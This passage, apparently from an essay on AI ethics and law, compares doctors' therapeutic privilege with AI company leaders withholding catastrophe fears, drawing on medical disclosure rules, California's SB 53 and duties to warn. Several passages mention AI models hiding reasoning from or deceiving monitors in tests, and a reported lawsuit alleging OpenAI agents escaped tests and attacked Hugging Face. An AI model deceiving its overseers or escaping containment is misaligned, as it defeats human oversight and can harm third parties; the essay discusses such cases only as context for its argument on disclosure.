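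Many doctors think the standard for patients is too strict. AMGA, which represents medical groups, wants regulators to recognize mental and emotional harm when a clinician has assessed it for the individual patient, and to allow delays of up to 72 hours for sensitive results. The College of American Pathologists has also pressed for psychological harm to count. They have a point, since severe depression can do more damage than many physical injuries, and courts count psychological harm when they consider therapeutic privilege. But nearly all the patients in the survey by Steitz and colleagues wanted immediate access, even after seeing abnormal results.

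Federal officials took comments until February 27, 2026 on a proposal that, according to the law firm McDermott, would let providers deny requests for electronic records in fewer circumstances. In August the exception for preventing harm still had the conditions listed above.

### A three-day pause in Texas

Hospitals can't avoid these conditions by delaying every patient's results for a few days. ONC rejected such blanket delays in *Would the Preventing Harm Exception cover a “blanket” several day delay* (2021). A doctor worried about one patient can still decide before the test to withhold the result, because she already knows what it might show.

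Texas instead made the delay compulsory. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 922*, in force since September 1, 2025, bars anyone from releasing a sensitive result to a patient electronically before the third day after the result is final. It covers pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and tests that may reveal a genetic marker. The federal rules make an exception for delays that another law requires, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Texas Medical Association's *TMA’s First 2025 Legislative Victory Protects Sensitive Test Results* reports that any delay beyond the three days counts as information blocking, and that Texas was the second state to pass such a law, after Kentucky.

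The statute sets this wait in days, although people often describe it as 72 hours. If a report is final late on a Monday evening, the hospital can put it online just after midnight on Thursday, a little over two days later.

Under the law, a doctor can still phone the patient within the hour. According to an analysis for the Texas Legislature, the law was meant to let doctors deliver serious news themselves, because patients who learn of a cancer from a website may be more anxious and may misunderstand the diagnosis. The delay is quite different from therapeutic privilege, because nobody decides that the patient can't bear the news, and she can read it once the delay ends whether or not her doctor thinks she is ready.

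The three-day pause applies even to patients who would rather know at once, and the law doesn't require the doctor to call during it. If she doesn't call, the patient waits three days and still reads the result alone. The law also sets no penalty for hospitals that ignore it.

### Where doctors may still tell the family instead

Concealment has a firmer legal basis in China. Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires doctors to explain risks and alternatives to the patient, but lets them explain these to close relatives instead if telling the patient would be "inappropriate". Chen and Ye (2026), in *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, point out that the code doesn't define the word. A Chinese legal commentary applies it to cases where the news may have adverse psychological effects because of the patient's illness,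 age, personality or resilience. That could include almost anyone nervous about an operation. The doctor doesn't have to record the reasons, consult a colleague or reconsider later.

Chen and Ye cite a 2024 survey of 368 young Chinese doctors by Xu and Yuan. Most went along with families who asked them to withhold information in the patient's best interest, although many felt uncomfortable about it. The survey wasn't a national sample, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. But it suggests that doctors often treat a family's preference as medical evidence that the information would harm the patient.

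The Chinese rule has one advantage over complete silence, because somebody close to the patient hears the news. If the doctor in *Pittman* had followed it, he might have told the patient's wife about the HIV, or a brother, since the code doesn't say which relative comes first.

Polish law is narrower. According to Chen and Ye, it lets doctors withhold some information when disclosure would be bad for the patient, but a patient who asks for the diagnosis keeps the right to know it. They want China to adopt the same limit. They would also allow withholding only when the disclosure itself would cause serious and foreseeable harm, and would require a written record of the reasons and regular review.

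The right to ask mainly protects patients who suspect that something is wrong, as the UK Supreme Court recognized in *Montgomery*.

### What a company leader could do

An AI leader who believes his technology may cause a catastrophe could adapt these rules fairly easily. He would begin by saying what he believes and how sure he is. The General Medical Council tells doctors to explain whether they are unsure about something themselves or whether it is inherently uncertain. A leader might say that he puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in ten, that this is a judgment and not a measurement, and that colleagues he respects would say one in fifty. He could add that his company doesn't yet know whether its methods for detecting deception in AI models work but expects to learn more from tests this year. This second kind of doubt is more useful to listeners because they can ask later how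 the tests turned out.

He would then say what can be done. British doctors have to describe the options, including doing nothing, and give reasons for the one they recommend. They should also mention any conflict of interest. For AI, the options might include carrying on, slowing down or requiring outside tests before a company trains a larger model. A leader who prefers to carry on can argue for that, but he should mention that he stands to make a great deal of money from it. People may find a danger less distressing if they hear about possible responses at the same time, although nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

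A company's leader can time the news carefully. Suppose tests show that a new model may have hidden its reasoning from the people monitoring it. The leader could reasonably take two or three weeks to find out whether the result is real, and might need to fix a security flaw before anyone describes it in public. If he followed the British guidance, he would say in the meantime that the company was investigating a serious result, name a date for the full report, and record why he was waiting. He could also follow the Texas example by giving the report to an outside evaluator, with instructions to publish it on that date even if the company wasn't ready.

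One objection is that people may imagine something worse than the truth while they wait, as the Supreme Court of Canada noted about patients who can't see their files. This is a reason to keep the wait short and say as much as possible at the start.

Staged disclosure does less to justify silence from a leader who has believed for years that AI might kill everyone. He has no result to check or flaw to fix before he speaks. Waiting until "the public is ready" isn't a definite plan, because it has no date and only he can say when that time has come.

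A leader who delays disclosure must still answer direct questions truthfully. If a journalist asks whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction, he may say that he does and decline to give a probability, but he must not say that everything is under control unless he believes it. The Polish rule suits public figures better than patients because journalists and legislators can ask on behalf of people who wouldn't think to, but it works only if the leader takes their questions.

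Briefing officials privately doesn't replace any of this. The AMA lets a doctor tell someone else instead of the patient if the patient has asked for that. Voters choose their representatives, but they haven't asked them to hear about a possible catastrophe and keep it to themselves. A leader who briefs ministers and tells the public nothing is closer to following the Chinese rule, with officials in the place of relatives. The officials may respond sensibly, but voters can't judge that if they don't know about the warning.

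### California's SB 53

California has put some of this into law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

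The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in the version that took effect on January 1, 2026, sets out the main duties. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The prohibition doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

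A kind motive would probably not protect a leader who told the public that the danger was negligible while believing the opposite. Good faith normally requires a speaker to believe what he says, and the statement must also be reasonable. Saying nothing about his own beliefs would probably not break this rule, because he would have made no statement. The section requires companies to publish assessments of their models, but it doesn't require executives to give their own estimates of the chance of disaster.

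The ban on misleading statements could even make leaders quieter, because a cautious lawyer might advise executives that the safest way to avoid misleading anyone about catastrophe is never to mention it. The good-faith exception reduces this worry, and so does the smaller penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. In September 2026, more than eight months after the law took effect, Amodei and Altman still spoke publicly about losing control of AI, though they might have said more without the law.

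California can also challenge false reassurance under older laws. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, citing state unfair competition and nuisance laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The allegations concern the company's safeguards, and the state attributes the conduct to a culture of rapid growth, not to a wish to spare people distress.

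SB 53 also limits what a company may remove from the documents it has to publish. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Public fear isn't on the list. A company might argue that panic threatens public safety, but it would have to show that the redaction was necessary. It would also have to describe and justify the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Telling readers that a passage was removed because it was too frightening would probably alarm them. These requirements resemble the British one for doctors who delay, since readers can see that something is missing and the company has to keep a record of it.

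The law requires less public disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer has to publish its general approach to the risks of internal use. It also has to send summaries of its actual assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the section doesn't require it to publish them. The employees in Mills's report were most worried about these unreleased models, so officials may learn of the most serious dangers well before the public does, if the public learns of them at all.

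In July 2026, California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face either, but OpenAI revealed it anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which it defined narrowly as conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. In November, Ziosi still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed.

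The state did add outside checks that autumn. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws that set up a system of independent AI audits. Auditors could help show whether a company's published account of its models is accurate. They would find it harder to learn whether its chief executive privately expects a catastrophe, unless he has written it down or told someone willing to repeat it.

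## Whether the comparison between doctors and AI leaders holds

An AI company leader who keeps people ignorant to spare them fear has a weaker excuse than a doctor who does the same, but may still have no duty to speak. Doctors owe their patients information, and it isn't obvious that a company leader owes the public any. The leader probably does owe it if the company is helping to create the danger, or if he has already told people not to worry.

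### The argument from doctors to leaders

The comparison supports an argument like this:

1. A doctor has medical training, can examine the patient, and must act in her interest.
2. Even so, a doctor may withhold a material risk for the patient's own good only rarely, and only with evidence that hearing it would seriously harm her.
3. Doctors have so little freedom largely because they misjudge what patients can bear, and because silence often suits the doctor.
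4. A company leader knows far less about the people listening to him, has no duty of loyalty to them, and gains if they stay calm.
5. Someone who is more likely to misjudge his hearers, and who has more to gain from silence, has a weaker claim to withhold information for their good.

The leader therefore has a weaker claim than the doctor to withhold information. If a doctor may not do so, the leader certainly may not. People can accept this reasoning without agreeing on how much freedom doctors should have. Someone who follows the American Medical Association, which no longer accepts therapeutic privilege, will conclude that the leader has no claim at all. Someone like Lipkin, who thinks that hearing too much can badly damage some patients, may allow the leader a little freedom.

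The argument depends on why doctors have so little freedom to withhold the truth. Buchanan argued that they can't tell how a patient's life would go with and without it. If that is the reason, a leader who has never met his audience is even less able to judge. But courts also limit the privilege because the patient is deciding about her own body. That reason would apply even to a doctor whose judgment was always right, and it applies to AI only if the public also has a decision to make.

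Loyalty also complicates the comparison. A doctor's loyalty gives her patient some reason to trust her when she thinks silence is best, but it is also part of why she has a duty to tell the patient things. Suppose a stranger on a train notices that a mole on your neck looks cancerous. He is less able than your doctor to judge what you can bear, but he is also less at fault if he says nothing.

### Whether there is a duty to disclose

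A privilege is an exception to a duty, so a person without the duty doesn't need the exception. Suppose your uncle refuses to lend you money because he thinks debt would be bad for your character. Even if you convinced him that this is a silly reason, he wouldn't have to lend you the money, because he was free to refuse without giving any reason. Similarly, an AI leader could admit that he meets none of the conditions for therapeutic privilege but argue that he never needed it, because he has no duty to disclose his fears. On this view, the medical comparison shows only that sparing the public fear is a poor reason for silence.

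The doctor's duty to disclose seems to come from a relationship with the patient that AI leaders don't have with the public. Hadskis quotes the Supreme Court of Canada, which said in *McInerney* that the relationship between physician and patient "gives rise to the physician's duty" to disclose. The court also thought that doctors treat patients more effectively when patients trust them.

Philosophers have found the doctor's duty to inform patients hard to explain even within medicine. MacDougall (2021), in *Must Consent Be Informed?*, points out that people can consent to most transactions without extensive disclosure of risks and benefits. He argues that attempts to derive the doctor's duty directly from a general right to autonomy have failed, and bases it instead on Kant's view that a state has the authority to decide what counts as consent in different kinds of dealings. If he is right,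 AI leaders don't have a duty like the doctor's until a legislature creates one. California has created such a duty for companies' risk assessments, but not for a leader's private estimate of the danger.

American law has long allowed people to keep useful information to themselves. *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (Langevoort, 2025) describes *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), in which a merchant named Organ learned that the War of 1812 was over. Peace was sure to raise the price of tobacco, so he bought a large amount from another merchant, Laidlaw, without mentioning the news. The Supreme Court held that he had no general duty to share it.

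The law is nearly as lenient when lives are at stake. Bachar (2024), in *Informed Bystanders' Duty to Warn*, quotes a New Hampshire court that imagined a man watching a train approach a two-year-old on the track. The court thought the man had a moral duty to save the child, which he could do at no risk to himself, but would owe no damages if he did nothing.

Even if AI leaders don't have a doctor's duty to disclose, they still have a duty not to deceive people, which doesn't depend on being their doctor. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, sees a large, principled difference between lying to or misleading someone and merely not revealing what one knows. He also finds no good argument that a flat lie is worse than deceiving someone by implication. So a leader can cite the lack of a duty to disclose to defend staying silent, but not to defend misleading the public with reassuring hints.

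A leader who says he kept quiet for the public's sake seems to accept that his silence would otherwise have needed explaining. He might answer that he was thinking about kindness, not duty. Even so, the objection succeeds only if he has no duty to disclose.

### Creating the danger

The man beside the railway had not put the child on the track, and American courts treat people differently when they have helped create a danger, even innocently. Bachar cites an Indiana case in which a company had a duty to act after its escalator injured a child's hand, even though the company had not been careless.

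Employers have a related obligation to their workers. Faden and Beauchamp's *The Right To Know In The Workplace* describes a growing consensus that workers have a right to know about health hazards and that somebody has a moral obligation to tell them. In 1977 several American federal agencies told the Senate that workers had a right to know whether they were exposed to regulated hazards. Unlike workers, the public isn't paid for its exposure to AI and can't escape it by changing jobs, which makes it more unfair to keep people ignorant. But the public has no protection as simple as the mask a worker can put on after learning that a solvent is toxic.

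A duty to tell people about every risk would be absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's question of how small a chance of harm can violate someone's rights. If every increase in risk did so, nobody could drive through a town. The entry suggests that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations often override it. One is fair exchange. I may endanger you by driving because you may do the same to me, and we both benefit from being able to drive.

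AI doesn't fit this exchange of risks well, because hardly anyone can expose an AI company's leaders to a comparable risk in return. A leader could reply that the public will get cures for diseases instead. That might make the exchange fair, but people can't judge that without knowing roughly how large the risk is. A leader who uses the benefits to justify the danger therefore has a reason to disclose both.

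Suppose a leader believes there is a 10% chance AI will kill everyone and that his company accounts for one hundredth of that risk. By his own estimate, the company exposes every living person to a one in 1,000 chance of death. That is forty times the higher estimate of the risk in *Meyer*, where the judge held that the radiologist should have mentioned the risk.

A person with good reasons for exposing others to a danger may still have to tell them about it. Anna's surgeon thinks that his operation lowers her overall risk of a stroke, but he still has to tell her how likely a stroke is during surgery. The same applies to the leader, even if he thinks that his company makes the world safer overall because less careful rivals would otherwise be ahead.

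Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes two ways of thinking about the risk of an action, one based on probability and the other, as the title suggests, on what would normally happen. If a careful driver kills a pedestrian, something unusual has probably gone wrong, such as a brake failure. If a company builds a superintelligence before it has a plan for aligning it, a disaster wouldn't need an unusual explanation. This makes the company's risk harder to excuse than the driver's, even if the probabilities are the same.

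A leader might also say that the public has accepted the risk by using chatbots and not objecting. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warns that on this reasoning people would count as consenting to everything they didn't oppose, including things they may not have noticed or understood. She adds that agreeing to something under one description doesn't mean agreeing to its consequences, even likely ones. Someone who lets a chatbot draft her letters hasn't therefore agreed to a risk of extinction.

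This duty applies to the leaders of companies building the most advanced models, and less clearly to someone who runs a small firm that uses those models to sort invoices. A university researcher who worries about AI but doesn't build it doesn't have this duty, because they don't create the danger. The duty to disclose the danger is also clearer than any duty to disclose a leader's exact estimate of its probability. Disclosure doesn't make the risk acceptable, but it lets the people exposed to it seek protection.

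### Having already reassured people

A leader can also acquire a duty to disclose by speaking. The legal guide *Fraud by Non-Disclosure* explains that silence normally isn't fraud under American law, but it can be when someone has told part of the truth and left a false impression, or when new information makes their earlier statement misleading. *Negligent Nondisclosure* extends much the same rule to people who carelessly leave out the rest.

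The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) shows that liability can depend on whether someone has spoken. Macquarie's subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contained about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell 41%.

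An investor sued Macquarie under the main American rule against securities fraud. The court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even when another regulation required the company to disclose the information. It defined a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no special significance. The investor could still win by showing that Macquarie's silence had made one of its statements misleading, and the securities regulator could still enforce the disclosure rules.

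Langevoort thinks pure silence is rare. He objects to courts that read corporate statements word by word, because investors hear them as part of a conversation and learn a lot from how managers answer questions. In one of his examples, a company's largest customers have cut their orders because of poor quality. The chief executive plans a talk about an exciting new product and careful cash management, both genuine, and promises not to mention the customers. Her talk could mislead investors about how the company was doing even if every sentence in it were true.

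AI leaders can mislead people in the same way. If a leader promises that today's children will grow up in a world without cancer, listeners will reasonably assume that he expects them to survive to adulthood. If he privately thinks there is a one in ten chance that they won't, he has left out something that would change how people understand the promise. But if he says only that his new model writes code twice as fast as the old one, he hasn't reassured anyone about catastrophe.

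A leader may also have changed his mind. Mendelsohn and Brush (2015), two securities lawyers, distinguish a duty to correct a statement that was false when made from a duty to update one that later events made false. Courts are generally more willing to require a correction than an update, though not when the original statement was vague or the new information is unreliable. If a leader sincerely called the danger negligible in 2023 and came to believe otherwise in 2026, the relevant duty would be the duty to update. A lawyer might tell him that it didn't apply because his original statement was vague and his new view was only an opinion.

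That advice would be less persuasive as ethics. If people still rely on what he told them, he knows he led them to a belief he no longer holds. He could correct this in a minute by saying he is more worried than he used to be.

These laws protect investors and people making deals, but someone watching an interview has usually bought nothing. The comparison therefore supports a moral duty better than a legal one. A leader who has never said anything reassuring also has nothing to correct, so a rule based only on past statements would encourage cautious leaders never to discuss the subject.

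### Knowing something other people need

Some duties to warn apply to people who neither created the danger nor reassured anyone. The Online Ethics Center discusses a researcher who learns that a particular person is at risk of a fatal disease. It argues from conventional morality that anyone who knows of a threat to someone's life should warn that person if they can do so without serious harm to themselves.

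Scientists in other fields have also felt that they should speak out. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, quotes one who thought it "totally unethical" to know about coming harm and say nothing. Another considered it a duty to give public talks but thought that people should then form their own views and vote. The two disagreed about whether to campaign, but both thought that they should share what they knew. An AI leader could likewise tell people about the danger without campaigning.

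The best-known legal duty of this kind comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which Bachar describes. A student told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could easily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her.

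Bachar wants to extend the duty to what she calls informed bystanders, who have credible information about future harm that the potential victims lack. An example is an employer who knows that a former employee sexually harassed colleagues and is about to start work elsewhere. She finds that courts have tended to consider the person's expertise, how certain they are, how burdensome the warning would be, and whether they have power or a special position. She would drop the requirement of expertise. She also doesn't think the bystander must know which individual is in danger, which matters for AI because the possible victims include everyone.

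An AI leader has plenty of expertise and power but less certainty. Tarasoff's psychologist had heard a threat against a particular woman, and the employer knows what its former employee did, whereas the leader has a forecast that other experts reject. Warning the public takes him no effort, but it might lower his company's value by billions of dollars. That cost is small compared with what he thinks may happen, but it is more than courts usually ask a bystander to bear. Bachar is also proposing a change in the law, and under current law the leader would probably owe the public no such warning.

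This duty is strongest for information that only insiders have, such as an unpublished test in which a model deceived the people monitoring it. Arguments that AI might escape human control are already public, so people gain little when an executive repeats them. A leader's own belief is partly inside information too, because people reasonably want to know whether those who have seen unpublished tests are worried.

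The duty to disclose becomes stronger when the leader asks others for a decision. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that researchers have to disclose information mainly so that they don't illegitimately control a person's decision about whether to consent. Similarly, a leader who hides his fears from legislators while asking them not to regulate his company partly controls their decision. He has less control over what they decide if he stays out of politics.

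None of this requires a leader to publish everything he knows. O'Neill thinks people already face more complex information than they can use, and that adding more won't solve the problem. Most listeners would learn more from one plain sentence about what the leader expects than from a 300-page safety report that never states his conclusion.

The missing-duty objection therefore protects fewer leaders than it first appears to. It works for university researchers and many people who run ordinary businesses, but works badly for the head of a leading AI company who helps create the danger, knows unpublished test results and lobbies against regulation, particularly if he has also told people not to worry. Once he owes people the information, he needs an excuse for withholding it, and the argument from medicine shows that sparing them fear is a weaker excuse for him than for a doctor.

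### How patients and the public differ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that Plato used medicine to attack democracy, arguing that people should be governed by those able to govern, just as the sick go to a physician. Modern medicine gives patients, who are usually not experts, a veto over their doctors, so Anna can refuse her operation. A single citizen can't refuse AI, so she loses less than Anna does if nobody tells her about the danger.

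The jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet, which the encyclopedia entry mentions as a common defense of democracy, shows how much a small change in voters' judgment can matter. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Real voters copy one another and hear the same news, so neither figure is realistic. But voters can still lose a great deal together when millions of them share a small false impression, and a famous executive can give them one.

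A citizen's complaint about the risk itself is also more serious because she has no veto. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) rejects the comparison with weighing a new drug against its side effects, because the risks of AI are global. A patient who takes the drug accepts a danger to herself for her own benefit. The citizen's complaint is a reason to inform everyone about the risk, but not to require everyone's consent before going ahead.

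The estimate of Anna's stroke risk comes from counting past operations, while the leader's one in ten is a judgment about something that has never happened. This gives him some reason for caution, since listeners may mistake his number for a measurement. But a danger can be important even when it is uncertain. Passengers would want to know if engineers suspected a serious defect in their airplane's engine, and the engineers should delay the flight without waiting for proof, because a needless delay is much better than a crash.

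A measured rate is also easier to find elsewhere than a private belief. If Anna's surgeon didn't mention the stroke rate, she could look it up in a medical journal. An executive's silence hides his belief more completely because nobody can look it up.

He isn't the public's only source on the danger itself, though. Anna may depend entirely on her surgeon, but the public has already heard warnings about AI from other people, so the leader's silence withholds less from them and protects them less. Yet his silence can also do more harm than a stranger's, because people may assume that an insider has seen the evidence and would say something if it worried him, and so conclude that the other warnings are exaggerated.

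A mass audience almost certainly includes children and people who are depressed or recently bereaved. This difference favors silence more than the others do, because a leader can't withhold the news only from them. But he can leave out vivid descriptions of how everyone might die, since few adults need them to understand that he is worried.

Finally, public fear about AI could change what happens by leading to better laws, whereas Anna's fear might harm her heart but won't change how often this operation causes strokes in other people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that get little public attention. They also cite a study that credited nearly 300 American interest groups with measurable effects on policy since 1945. This research doesn't show that fear of extinction in particular would help.

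Alarm could also make matters worse. A frightened government might decide it had to build the most powerful AI before its enemies did, or careful engineers might leave a company and be replaced by careless ones. Langevoort describes a similar worry among managers, who fear that news of one unhappy customer will drive away others and turn a manageable problem into a disaster. They are sometimes right, but he also lists two less noble reasons for their silence: they hope the problem will go away, and they fear losing their jobs.

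A leader who sincerely expects a warning to make catastrophe more likely has a serious reason for silence, but not a therapeutic one. It depends on predicting how voters, rival companies and foreign governments will react, which is much harder than predicting whether Anna will have chest pain.

### A leader in an interview

Suppose an executive at a company that builds advanced models thinks privately that there is a one in ten chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. An interviewer asks him on live television whether people should be worried.

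The executive could answer that there is nothing to worry about because everything is under control. *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (Viebahn 2021) defines lying as asserting something one believes to be false, a definition most philosophers in the field would accept. On that definition he would be lying, whether or not he owed the public a duty to disclose.

The executive might say something more evasive, such as that he sleeps well at night. Viebahn discusses a doctor whose dying patient asks whether her son is well. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday but knows that he has since been killed. Telling the patient that he is fine would be a lie. If the doctor instead says that he was fine when she saw him yesterday, she misleads the patient without lying, and could later deny having claimed that he was alive. The executive could similarly deny having called AI safe, since he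 mentioned only his sleep.

Many people would forgive the doctor because the patient is dying and may have no decisions left that depend on the truth. The executive doesn't have that excuse, and if Lycan is right, he is not much better off than if he had lied outright.

The executive could also mislead viewers without meaning to. He may answer "no" to the question because he thinks worry does nobody any good. He would be giving sincere advice about how to live, but most viewers would take it to mean that the danger was small. If he wants to give that advice, he should first tell them that the danger isn't small.

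He could instead refuse to answer, but a direct question can give silence a meaning it wouldn't otherwise have. Laidlaw also said that he had asked Organ whether there was any news that would affect the price of tobacco, and Organ apparently stayed silent. The Supreme Court in *Laidlaw* treated this differently from ordinary silence and sent the case back to determine whether Organ had "imposed" on Laidlaw.

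What viewers learn from the refusal depends on who else would refuse. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the executive is worried or not. Suppose also that half of worried executives would refuse to answer, but only one in twenty of those who aren't worried. The probability that he is worried, given that he refuses, is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.91.

The refusal would therefore alarm viewers without telling them what he fears or how likely he thinks it is, even though he meant to spare them distress. If he is known to refuse all requests for predictions, even when his prediction would be cheerful, viewers learn almost nothing from a refusal. That kind of refusal is honest, but if he owes the public the information, he still hasn't given it.

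A partial answer can be honest or misleading. An AI leader might say that AI brings real risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and that his company tests every model carefully. All of that could be true, but a viewer would assume he had named the worst dangers he took seriously. He would also mislead people if he warned that AI agents might someday escape a test when his own company's agents had escaped one last month. Langevoort makes this point about investors, who need to hear when a possible risk has already happened.

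An AI leader could avoid misleading viewers by saying that he thinks a catastrophe is a serious possibility but would rather not put a number on it. Viewers wouldn't learn his estimate, but they also wouldn't come away believing the opposite of what he believes.

A fully candid answer would also include the number, how unsure he is of it, his company's part in creating the risk and what he wants governments to do. This could take less than a minute. It would upset some viewers, and a newspaper might print the number without the rest. Some people would also decide he was advertising.

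An AI leader with no duty to disclose may consistently refuse to answer, give an honest partial answer, or answer candidly. A duty to disclose rules out refusal, so he should give at least the honest partial answer. If his only motive is to spare people distress, he should find that acceptable, because he can leave out the number and the frightening details without hiding the danger.
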